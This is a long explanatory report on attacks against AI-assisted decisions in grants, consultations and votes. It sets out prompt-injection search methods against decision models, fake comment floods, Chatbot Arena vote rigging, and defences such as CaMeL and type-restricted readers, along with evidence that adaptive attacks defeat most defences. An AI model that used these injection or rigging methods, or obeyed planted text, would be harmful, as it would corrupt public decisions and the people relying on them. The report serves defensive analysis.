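Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *JevOut*. Their attacker adds ordinary-looking background sentences that leave the correct answer unchanged. They ran two versions of a search on 140 decisions that Jev had got right. One used the probabilities to choose which drafts to develop further, and the other used only whether a draft had produced the wanted answer. After 64 queries, the success rate was 7.1 percentage points higher with the probabilities. Hiding the scores would therefore have helped, but much less than the JevBreak table might suggest.

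Much of an attacker's gain seems to come from having many tries. In *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 465 attacks against Jev, the first draft worked 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. Attacks that ended within 24 queries, roughly one batch of drafts, already accounted for 29.0%.

Scores are also of little use to an attacker who can choose only from weak texts. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tried to make Jev select a harmful action in 510 simulated office and household tasks. Their search picked from 72 fixed variations and could not write new text. With 24 extra queries, it raised the average probability of the harmful action from 0.043 to 0.084, but the success rate only from 1.8% to 3.5%.

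### Three hundred attempts at 1%

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

The attacker would succeed about 95% of the time, and 69 attempts would be enough for an even chance.

Real attempts on the same application are not independent, partly because some applications are much easier to push through than others. Suppose 1% of applications can be pushed through with any planted text, and the rest with none. On average, an applicant then has a 1% chance of success, whether they try once or 300 times.

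Xu and colleagues' results fall between these two cases. One attempt succeeded on 16.9% of the 508 decisions that Jev had initially got right, and up to 64 separately written attempts succeeded on 48.0%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 64 would have succeeded more than 99.99% of the time. The actual rate was lower because repeated attempts failed on many of the decisions.

Feedback also makes attempts dependent, but in the attacker's favour, because each draft can build on the best one so far. When Xu and colleagues let the search build on its best draft, it succeeded on 61.4% of the same decisions. If, for example, the chance of success started at 1% and rose by one percentage point after every ten attempts, the attacker would have a 94% chance of success within 70 attempts, compared with 51% if the chance stayed at 1%.

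Applicants can practice on tasks other than the application that matters. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a search on 50 practice tasks, recorded which kinds of text worked, and then wrote one text for each new task without testing it first. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate against Jev from 36.0% without practice to 70.5%. Five practice tasks raised it to 50.5%. A service that allows only one attempt per applicant could therefore still receive text informed by earlier practice.

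Texts from Wang and colleagues' method worked only 4.0% of the time on Qwen-3.8-flash, a model that writes its answers. An attacker probably has to practise on the same kind of model as the target.

### What carries over to votes and awards

JevBreak's tasks are business and moderation decisions, with 15 records for each task, so its percentages do not predict how often someone could manipulate a vote or a grant. But governance can use the same arrangement, in which a person with an interest in the outcome writes the evidence and a model picks from a fixed list. Examples are a town that has a model label comments "for", "against" or "unclear", and an agency that has one sort applications into "fund", "discuss" and "reject".

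The type of question probably matters too. The two Jev models resisted attacks best when the record determined the answer. Attacks on them worked only 3% to 9% of the time when they had to sort complaints or identify a type of contract clause. But when the task was to guess which file a bug fix had changed, attacks worked at least 83% of the time on each of the seven models. An attacker can name a plausible file in the bug report without contradicting anything already there. Judging the merit of a research proposal looks more like the bug-fix task, since an applicant can add a favourable claim without contradicting the rest of the application.

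Votes and awards usually give less feedback than a complaints service does. A grant competition may run once a year, whereas the JevBreak search usually needed dozens of answers. An agency would lose this advantage if it let applicants test drafts on its model before the deadline.

People may catch some manipulated applications. The JevBreak texts openly state the answer the attacker wants, which a human reader would probably notice. Xu and colleagues' additions are harder to spot. In their study, three people judged each of 250 successful additions, and in 91.6% of cases a majority found the addition natural and saw nothing in it that should change the answer.

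### Auditable grant evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public funding agencies but reports no experiment. A model scores each application against a rubric (the agency's detailed scoring guide), and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency keeps the model and rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but applicants and auditors still need evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it had approved.

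The design considers six threats:

- An applicant tailors a proposal to the model's habits.
- An applicant hides instructions in the document.
- An insider changes the score afterwards.
- The agency runs the wrong model or rubric, by mistake or on purpose.
- Someone alters the application before the model reads it.
- The company hosting the system reads the secret model or rubric.

The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into. At startup, the processor hashes the model, rubric, instructions and software, producing a short fingerprint that changes if any of them change. The processor signs this fingerprint, and an outside verifier compares it with one the agency published in advance. The system also hashes the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model reads. After scoring, the protected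 area signs a record that links all these fingerprints to the model's output and the time.

With this record, an appeal board can confirm that the approved model and rubric produced the score and that nobody changed it later. The board has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever keeps the list of approved fingerprints, a job Bicakci would give to an independent body. The record does not prove that the score was fair or that the agency scored the application only once. If the model's scores vary, an insider could run it several times and file the score they preferred, unless the rules required exactly one logged run per application.

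Fingerprints and signed records do not stop a model from following instructions planted in an application. It is still the approved model, applying the approved rubric to the text the applicant submitted, so all the fingerprints match and the signed record authenticates the manipulated score.

Bicakci therefore adds a cleaning step that removes invisible characters and other hidden content, flags phrases that look like instructions, and records what it found. This step would have caught Hall's invisible message, but probably not background sentences like those in *JevOut*, which contain no instruction to detect. Bicakci accepts that some injections will get through.

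The design relies on secrecy to stop applicants from tailoring proposals to the model. But applicants receive a score report, which reveals something about how the model behaves. One report a year reveals little, though a group that submits many applications and compares its reports could learn much more.

### Limiting what applicants can learn

| Defence | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do | Cost to honest applicants |
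|---|---|---|---|
| Return only the decision | Knowing that a failed draft came close | Keep trying | They don't know how close they were |
| Limit attempts per verified person | Most of the tries | Recruit helpers or practise elsewhere | Identity checks |
| Delay results | The chance to revise during the round | Send many drafts at once | A longer wait |
| Fix submissions before scoring | Any revision after seeing a score | Submit a text practised elsewhere | Late mistakes stay in |

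If a service returns only its decision, an attacker can partly make up for the missing score by asking the same question repeatedly. Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface, which returns no probabilities. They asked each question nine times and estimated each answer's probability from how often it appeared. The attack still reached 76.5% of its targets, compared with 88.2% when the model returned probabilities, but each success cost at least seven times as much. Other differences between the two interfaces may explain part of the drop. Letting the model reason at length before answering cut the rate further, to 59.9%.

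A limit on attempts has to be very low to be effective. Birur and colleagues point out that 60 queries spread over a day can look like normal use. The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account. Even then, members of a research group could get around the limit by each submitting a version of the same proposal.

Delaying results prevents an applicant from improving a draft within a round, but the applicant can still submit 24 drafts at once and hope one works. Combining the delay with a limit on attempts is therefore much more effective than using either alone.

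Locking submissions before scoring suits grant competitions best, since they already have deadlines. Each applicant would submit one application per round and get no feedback until the next. The agency would record each application's fingerprint, score it after the deadline and release all the results together. To help honest applicants avoid simple mistakes, ordinary code could check for missing pages or budget errors before the deadline without revealing how the model would score the application.

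Birur and colleagues also examined a defence in which a person reviews any decision with a confidence below 0.85. On four models, including both versions of Jev, attackers could change at most 4.9% of confident decisions while the model's reported confidence stayed high. The share was about one in five on gpt-6-luna and decider-4b, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. Failed attacks also pushed 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below the threshold, which would give reviewers many extra cases. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) advises against using the model's probability to choose cases for review, because the decisions that its attacks reversed were not close ones. An agency whose panel reads every application avoids this problem, as long as the panel does not skim the ones the model scored highly.

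### Reasons and appeals

Someone refused public money has a strong claim to know why, but an explanation also gives them feedback that could help them score higher next time. Bicakci's signed record does not resolve this conflict. It can show an unsuccessful applicant that the agency followed its declared process, but the fingerprint of a secret rubric does not reveal what the rubric rewards. If the rubric unfairly favours a certain style of proposal, the record shows only that the agency applied it consistently.

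The agency should publish the criteria and their rough weights before the round, because applicants need them to write a sensible proposal. It can keep its exact instructions to the model secret from applicants as long as an appeal board can read them. Withholding the exact score is also easier to justify than withholding the criteria, because a probability to two decimal places is of little use to an honest applicant but helps someone search for changes that raise it.

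Written reasons are more useful to honest applicants. An applicant who learns that a proposal had no plan for recruiting participants can write a better proposal. Reasons may also help applicants tailor next year's proposals to the model, but the agency can reduce that risk by giving reasons only after the results are final. If the model rejects applications without a human decision, its score is part of the reason for the rejection, and withholding it is much harder to defend.

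People should decide appeals by reading the original application, the rubric, the model's output and the report on what the cleaning step found. Running the model again could repeat its mistake. Letting the applicant edit the text and have it rescored would bring back the feedback that the deadline removed.

Appeals will rarely expose successful manipulation, because an applicant who has tricked the model into giving a high score has no reason to appeal. To find those cases, the agency would need reviewers who had not seen the model's scores to check a random sample of the applications it funded.

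## Mass comments and rapid feedback

Someone who floods a consultation with false comments can succeed without the model making a mistake, unlike an applicant who keeps revising one application to get a wrong answer. Suppose the town that is thinking of closing its shopping street to cars receives 1,000 real comments, 700 of them in favour, and one person then sends 4,000 false comments against. Support among the comments falls from 70% to 14% (700 of 5,000), and a model would be correct to tell the council that most comments oppose the closure. Defences against prompt injection wouldn't detect the false comments, because none of them contains a planted instruction.

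The false comments also inflate turnout. If the town requires 2,000 responses for a valid consultation, the 4,000 false ones meet that quorum by themselves, even though only half the required number of residents took part.

Officials pay attention to the number of comments partly because writing one takes some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, argues that public engagement relies on this effort to show that people care, and that AI can reduce the effort to zero. But flooding officials with comments already took little effort before people could use language models.

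### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery, as Arbel (2021) explains in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated them and concluded in a May 2021 report that nearly 18 million were fake, according to passages reprinted by CircleID (2021).

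About 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal and used the names of real people. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for the campaign that produced them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That comes to about 50 cents per comment. The coalition hired six companies to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up the responses instead. The report in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* describes one comment that carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

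The other 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and used invented names. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them with software that generated the names and addresses. Investigators could not determine who sent the remaining 1.6 million, Threatpost reports.

The FCC repealed the rules, but nobody appears to have shown that the comments affected its decision. The numbers of fake comments on the two sides were nearly equal. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes an internal planning document that described the industry's comments as "cover" for the proposed repeal. This suggests the planners wanted to create the appearance of public support for a decision the FCC already favoured.

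Outside investigations of the comments came too late to help the FCC. BuzzFeed News investigated millions of them in 2019, two years after the consultation, according to its article *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. The Attorney General's report came two years later.

### Twenty thousand emails to an air-quality board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times, in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered software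 for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had used the software to run the opposition campaign.

It is not clear that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick offers clients an AI writing tool, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper after the story came out that AI had not written them. He said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, but would not explain how it had produced the messages.

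The district's staff became suspicious and examined the emails' language and metadata. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes some of the oddities. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. A service that sends emails on behalf of real supporters could produce the same pattern, which weakens the shared address as evidence of fraud.

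Staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied. Two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them, though Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, their replies would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being false. They probably weren't, since people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The district could not reach a conclusion, and Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun by March 2026.

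The evidence that the emails changed the vote is also weak. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink credited CiviClick with helping to change the outcome, but he did so in a sponsored article that promoted the campaign.

Board members had other reasons to vote no. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the original newspaper story, reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members cited the cost to property owners and the strain on the electric grid. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, county officials on the air board attributed the outcome to more than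 250 people who spoke against the rules, although the newspaper counted about 250 participants from both sides. At least two of the seven opponents would have had to vote yes for the rules to pass, and nobody has identified one who changed position because of the emails.

### California's new law

The South Coast case led Cabaldon to introduce SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that he also cited a San Francisco Bay Area campaign in which ten people denied writing letters sent in their names.

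The law, *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have a right to comment, attend meetings or request records. It also forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments if they do not send many more than an ordinary person would. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted that AI helps individuals draft comments, a benefit this exception protects.

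The ban applies only to fakes made with AI. It would probably not have covered the companies that made up responses in 2017, and it may not cover the South Coast emails if Clevinger is right about how CiviClick produced them. Other laws against impersonation might apply in both cases.

The law also lets agencies use tools that detect AI-generated material. Even an accurate tool would not show whether a comment was sincere. An agency that discarded everything written by AI could lose a sincere comment that a resident with poor English had a chatbot write, while keeping a false one that a hired firm wrote by hand.

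### How the UK government sorts responses

The UK government runs around 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on processing the responses, according to the government web page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Its Incubator for AI (i.AI) built a tool called Consult to do much of this work. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consult Evaluation* that the tool generates a list of themes for each question and then assigns each response to the themes it mentions. The UK government says officials check the themes and the assignments on a dashboard.

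The UK government measures Consult's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses, Consult scored 0.76. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a later consultation about the water industry, while human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with one another. Consult therefore seems to agree with human reviewers at least as well as they agree with one another.

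Comparing Consult's output with reviewers' does not test how well it handles a flood of false responses. If 4,000 false responses complain about parking, both Consult and a careful reviewer should file them under parking. Consult would get a perfect score on those responses, and parking would become the most common theme. It is unclear whether i.AI has separately tested the tool on false or hostile submissions. It could do this by adding known fakes, some copied and some individually worded, to a finished consultation, then measuring how much the themes change and whether officials notice.

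Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the Scottish test, reports that Consult had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes and gives a median review time of 23 seconds. If that is the time per response, an official would need about six and a half hours to check the town's 1,000 real comments and 32 hours to check all 5,000. A flood of comments can therefore overload the officials who check them as well as distort the totals.

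### Rigged votes in Chatbot Arena

Feedback can also take the form of votes, as it does on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score r and estimates the chance that model a beats model b as:

1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together.

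The obvious way to promote a model, recognising its answers and voting for it whenever it appears, is slow because any one model appears in only about 1% of matches. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

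Min and colleagues found a much more efficient method, which uses every match. Suppose an attacker wants to move the tenth-ranked model up to ninth. Whenever the current ninth-ranked model appears, the attacker votes for its opponent, which lowers its score. Matches between other models help too, because the site fits all the scores together and a change in one can shift the rest. The attacker has to know which models are playing, so they trained a classifier to recognise models by their answers. When they tested it on real answers from three models on the site, it was right 22 to 30 times out of 30, depending on the model and the questions.

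Min and colleagues tested the method on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, to avoid corrupting the real ranking. They report that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank. When the attacker knew the models' names and cast 20,000 rigged votes, the method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for the obvious approach. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a match.

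They then made the simulation more realistic, with 25 models that the attacker had to identify from their answers. The target rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the record of past votes, and by three with only the published scores.

The number of votes an attacker needs determines whether a rate limit works. If the site allows 50 votes a day from each internet connection, an attacker who needs 10,000 votes must use 200 connections for a day, or one connection for 200 days. An attacker who needs 500 can cast them from one connection in ten days.

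Min and colleagues also tried three defences that look at the votes themselves:

- Suspending users who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid the suspension by voting at random in those matches.
- A statistical test looked for users whose votes differed from normal behaviour. It caught the version of the new method that uses past votes, until the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The version that uses only published scores was hard to detect from the start.
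- Discarding votes against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

The last defence also discards honest votes. When a model has a 70% chance of winning, about 30% of sincere voters prefer the other answer, so the filter makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

A town that asked residents to compare projects two at a time and scored the projects with the same formula would be open to the same attack. The attacker would not need a classifier, because the projects would be named. The town would also have far fewer than 1.7 million honest votes, so each rigged vote would probably change the scores more.

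If a developer later used rigged feedback to train a model, the model might give worse answers to everyone, including people who never saw the ranking. Deleting the votes from the ranking would not undo this, and the developer would have to retrain the model without them.

### Four remedies for the town's consultation

The town with 700 supporters and 300 opponents would have to remove more than 3,600 of the 4,000 false comments, or over 90%, for supporters to appear to be the majority again. The table gives rough results for four remedies under made-up but plausible assumptions.

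| Remedy | Assumption | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 14% |
| Remove duplicates | The false comments are all identical | 50% |
| Remove duplicates | Each false comment has its own wording | 6.5% |
| Verify identity | The check stops 95% of false comments and puts off 20% of real people | 56% |
| Limit rates | The false comments all come from one connection | 54% |
| Limit rates | The false comments come from 14 connections | 14% |
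| Invite a random sample | 400 residents reply, and residents are split like the real commenters | About 70%, give or take 4.5 points |

**Removing duplicates** can make the result worse. In the example, 400 of the 700 supporters sent the same letter from a residents' association. After the town reduces those letters to one, only 301 comments in favour remain. If the false comments are also identical, the town counts them as one too, and the real 70% majority becomes an even split. If someone used a language model to word each false comment differently, the town keeps all 4,000 and removes only comments from real supporters.

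This remedy therefore excludes people who rely on form letters, often because they have little time or confidence in their writing. The town could instead group identical comments and show the council how many people sent each one. That would include these people, but the town would still have to decide whether the senders were real.

**Verifying identity** works better if the town sends each person a confirmation link or code when they comment. Checking names against a public register would not have stopped the 8.5 million net neutrality comments sent in real people's names. Asking people afterwards is not enough either. Only 3% of the people the South Coast district contacted replied, and at that rate the town would confirm about 29 of its 1,000 real comments.

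Every extra step deters some real people, and it may deter some groups more than others. If the check put off 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents, apparent support would be 51% instead of 56%. The people most likely to drop out include those who lack official documents, struggle with websites or fear that their employer or landlord will see what they wrote. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, suggests asking for no more than a ZIP code, because people worry about data leaks. That would put off fewer residents, but an attacker can easily look up a local ZIP code. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor quoted in the same article, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This would help those who fear exposure, as long as they trust the town to keep their names private.

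**Rate limiting** helps only against an attacker with few connections. In the example, each connection can send ten comments a day for 30 days, or 300 in total, so an attacker with 14 connections could send all 4,000 false comments within the limit. Residents who share a connection at a library, school or care home could be blocked because others had used up the day's allowance. The limit is still useful because staff can start by investigating connections that reach it every day.

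**Inviting a random sample** prevents the attacker from choosing who takes part. The town must draw the names from a list of residents, such as the electoral roll. If it sampled the comments instead, about 80% of the sample would be false. With 100 replies instead of 400, the margin of error would double to about nine points. That margin would not include any bias from supporters and opponents replying at different rates. The sample might also show that residents as a whole disagree with those who chose to comment.

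A random sample leaves out anyone missing from the list, such as recent arrivals, and it leaves out nearly everyone else by chance. If the town has 20,000 adults and invites 1,000 of them, a shopkeeper on the street has a one-in-20 chance of being invited, however much the closure would affect the business. The town could use the sample to estimate support and still read the open comments for arguments, such as one based on a delivery problem that only the shopkeepers know about.

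## Defences by design and the test suites that exist

A resident with a verified identity can still plant an instruction in a comment. Some designers therefore assume that planted text will sometimes mislead a model, and they limit what the misled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an AI agent that uses software tools has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard, so each design it recommends prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

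### A plan written before the model reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. The planner sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a complete plan as a short program before the system opens any. Ordinary code then runs the plan and calls a second model, the reader, whenever a step needs something from the outside text. The reader cannot change the plan's structure, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

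Suppose an official asks the system to summarise the comments and send the summary to the town clerk. The plan has three steps: fetch the comments, have the reader summarise them, and send the result to the clerk's address. An instruction in one of the comments to email a newspaper as well has no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

Planted text could still do harm if the plan had the reader find the clerk's address in an email, since the reader might return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes the protection against this. The system labels values from untrusted sources and checks each tool call against short rules written in code before allowing or refusing it. One rule could block sending anything to an address that came from outside text.

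Tests of such designs often use AgentDojo, a suite in which an agent does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while exposed to text planted to divert it. The table shows GPT-4o results from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025).

| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
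| Markers around outside text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Model that filters outside text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it solved far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking. These figures come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence, also reports no successful attacks on CaMeL but says it solved only 30.0% of tasks. CaMeL also costs more to run because it reads about 2.8 times as much text as an ordinary agent and writes about 2.7 times as much, according to its developers' figures, which *Kairos* (2026) cites.

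A score of 0% does not prove that the design has no gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of how information flows through AI agents, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences.

Some of the lost tasks fail because the request leaves the steps to outside text, as in "do what the clerk's email asks". A vote is easier because its rules fix the steps in advance, so the town could write the plan itself without a planner model.

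### Answers without free text

A planner that never sees the outside text cannot make decisions that depend on it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob and colleagues let the reader send the planner only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list fixed in advance. None of these can hold an instruction, but a long series of them could encode a message, so they also cap the number of values the reader can send at once.

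In their shopping agent, for example, the reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent that decides what to buy receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, but never the reviews themselves.

| Agent | Success without defence | Success with defence | Attacks without defence | Attacks with defence |
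|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, but the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because bug reports often contain details that a category and a line number cannot convey. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields for it. The 0% result follows from the design. The test confirms it with only one injection text per agent, which would be weak evidence on its own.

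When a reader labels the town's comments so that code can count them, it should get one comment at a time. A planted instruction can then falsify only the label of the comment that contains it. If the reader labels 40 comments together, one planted instruction could make all 40 labels wrong.

Limiting a model to a fixed list of answers gives much less protection when the answer is itself the decision. Birur and colleagues attacked decision models that chose from a fixed list, and the attacks made them choose wrongly. An AI delegate that can answer only yes, no or abstain cannot send money to a stranger, but it can still cast the vote that a proposal's author wants.

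### One vote in which the model only summarises

Suppose the town now decides whether to close the street by a vote that needs at least 2,000 ballots and more yes votes than no votes. The town separates the ballot from the comment box and gives the model no tools.

| Step | Who does it | What planted text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Check who may vote | Code, using the electoral roll | Nothing |
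| Summarise the comments | Model | The summary |
| Record and count the votes | Code, from a fixed ballot | Nothing |
| Test the quorum and majority | Code | Nothing |
| Authorise the closure | Code, after both tests pass | Nothing |

Each person on the roll gets a single-use code. The ballot offers only "for", "against" and "abstain", so a voter has nowhere to write an instruction. If 1,180 people vote for the closure, 920 vote against and 50 abstain, turnout is 2,150 and both tests pass. The town's software then signs an order naming the street and the start date, and the public works department acts only on signed orders. If turnout were 1,950, the software would not sign, even if the model's summary reported overwhelming support.

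This design is close to how DAOs already vote. It assumes that engineers have dealt with ordinary software flaws such as SQL injection, and it relies on the electoral roll to keep out fake voters. The model's summary can affect whether the software signs the order only by influencing the people who read it before voting.

### When a gate is impossible to bypass

Requiring a signed order protects the street only if nobody can close it without one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines this condition exactly. The paper is a preprint from a security company and has not been peer reviewed.

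They start by listing every feasible way the action could happen, including software updates, emergency overrides and the replacement of lost credentials. If W is the set of all these ways, a gate is non-bypassable when:

W is not empty, and every member of W passes through the gate.

The first condition matters because a gate guarding an action that can never happen would otherwise count as secure.

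In the town, the signed order is one way to close the street. If the works manager can also phone a contractor to put up the barriers, the manager can bypass the gate, however good the voting software is. A refusal at the gate does not show that the street stayed open, because someone may have phoned the contractor.

A gate can also fail without anyone bypassing it. Wu and colleagues ask separately who can change its rule, satisfy it with inputs they create themselves, or switch it off. An IT administrator who lowers the quorum from 2,000 to 200 leaves the gate in place but makes it nearly useless. The Beanstalk attacker met the voting contract's conditions with borrowed money.

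Wu and colleagues count approvers by who controls them. Parts of a system that share an administrator or a method of recovering lost keys belong to one "trust domain". If one administrator can reconfigure all seven validators on an AI panel, the panel counts as one approver when the threat is that administrator or someone who has taken over their account.

They tried the method on a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route to an action required five separately controlled domains to act together, but a route that involved replacing a certificate, a kind of digital credential, required only three. They could not determine whether the deployed system has a route around its gate. The method also cannot guarantee that the analyst has found every hidden route, so a claim that a gate is impossible to bypass depends on how complete the analyst's list of routes is.

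### A false summary and a correct count

Planted text that cannot alter the vote count may still change what people believe when they vote. Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The plan has to include branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie pop-up. An attacker can put a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, so that the part of the agent that reads the screen mistakes it for a real one and the agent clicks on it. The agent still follows the plan exactly, but the attacker has influenced which branch it takes.

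Suppose one comment in the town causes the summary to claim falsely that the closure would stop ambulances from reaching nearby homes. The proposal has 1,180 votes for and 920 against, so if 131 supporters vote against it instead, it fails by 1,049 to 1,051. Every voter is eligible, the count is correct and no order goes out. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not stop an attacker from passing on false information.

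The town could restrict the summary to a fixed list of themes, with the number of comments on each. That would stop the model from inventing an ambulance problem, unless ambulances were on the list. But like tick-boxes, a fixed list would hide unexpected arguments.

Another option is to have a person approve the text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), an agent that needs free text from a web page has to ask the user, who sees the agent's question, the source text and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer. This is practical for a name on a web page, but an official would have to read all 1,000 comments to notice what a summary had left out. Linking each claim in the summary to its source comments would take less work and let readers see that the ambulance claim came from one person, but it would not reveal omissions.

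### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

In the AgentDojo comparison, the model that filters outside text did as well as CaMeL against attacks and solved more tasks. But the filter has to read the planted text, so text written to fool it might get through. AgentDojo's standard attacks do not reveal this difference between the two defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the filter, conclude that current test suites are too easy. They also found scoring faults, such as Agent Security Bench counting any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

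Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Designers often test a defence on a list of known attack texts, and some use such texts to build it. A good score may then show only that the defence recognises those texts. A real attacker can study the defence, write something new and revise it after each failure.

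The automated attacks worked by repeatedly writing texts, scoring the results and using the best to write more. One defence marks off the outside text and another repeats the user's request after it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three injection detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

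More than 500 people took part in an online contest. Together they broke every case in a selected set, while automated search broke 69%.

The automated attackers had some information that an outsider may lack, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt, but the contestants succeeded with only limited information. None of the 12 defences separates planning from reading as CaMeL does, so the results are not evidence against that design.

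They add to the doubts about the markers in Cai and colleagues' proposal checker, which was tested only against injection texts fixed in advance.

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, only show that determined attempts to break it have failed.

### AutoPI and the number of attempts

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes AutoPI, a tool for adaptive attacks. It works from a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 more specific ones. One model writes a text for each of the 132. When a text fails, a judge model diagnoses why, and the first model rewrites it. The attacker has black-box access but knows the user's task. After each attempt, it learns whether the attack worked and what visible actions the agent took.

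Damianakis and Psounis report results for three budgets. The smallest allows 133 attempts, one with AgentDojo's own attack text and one with each of the 132 texts in the catalogue. The second adds three rewrites of each catalogue text, for a total of 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. The third allows up to 601 attempts, using only AgentDojo's text and rewrites of it. The attack always stops at the first success.

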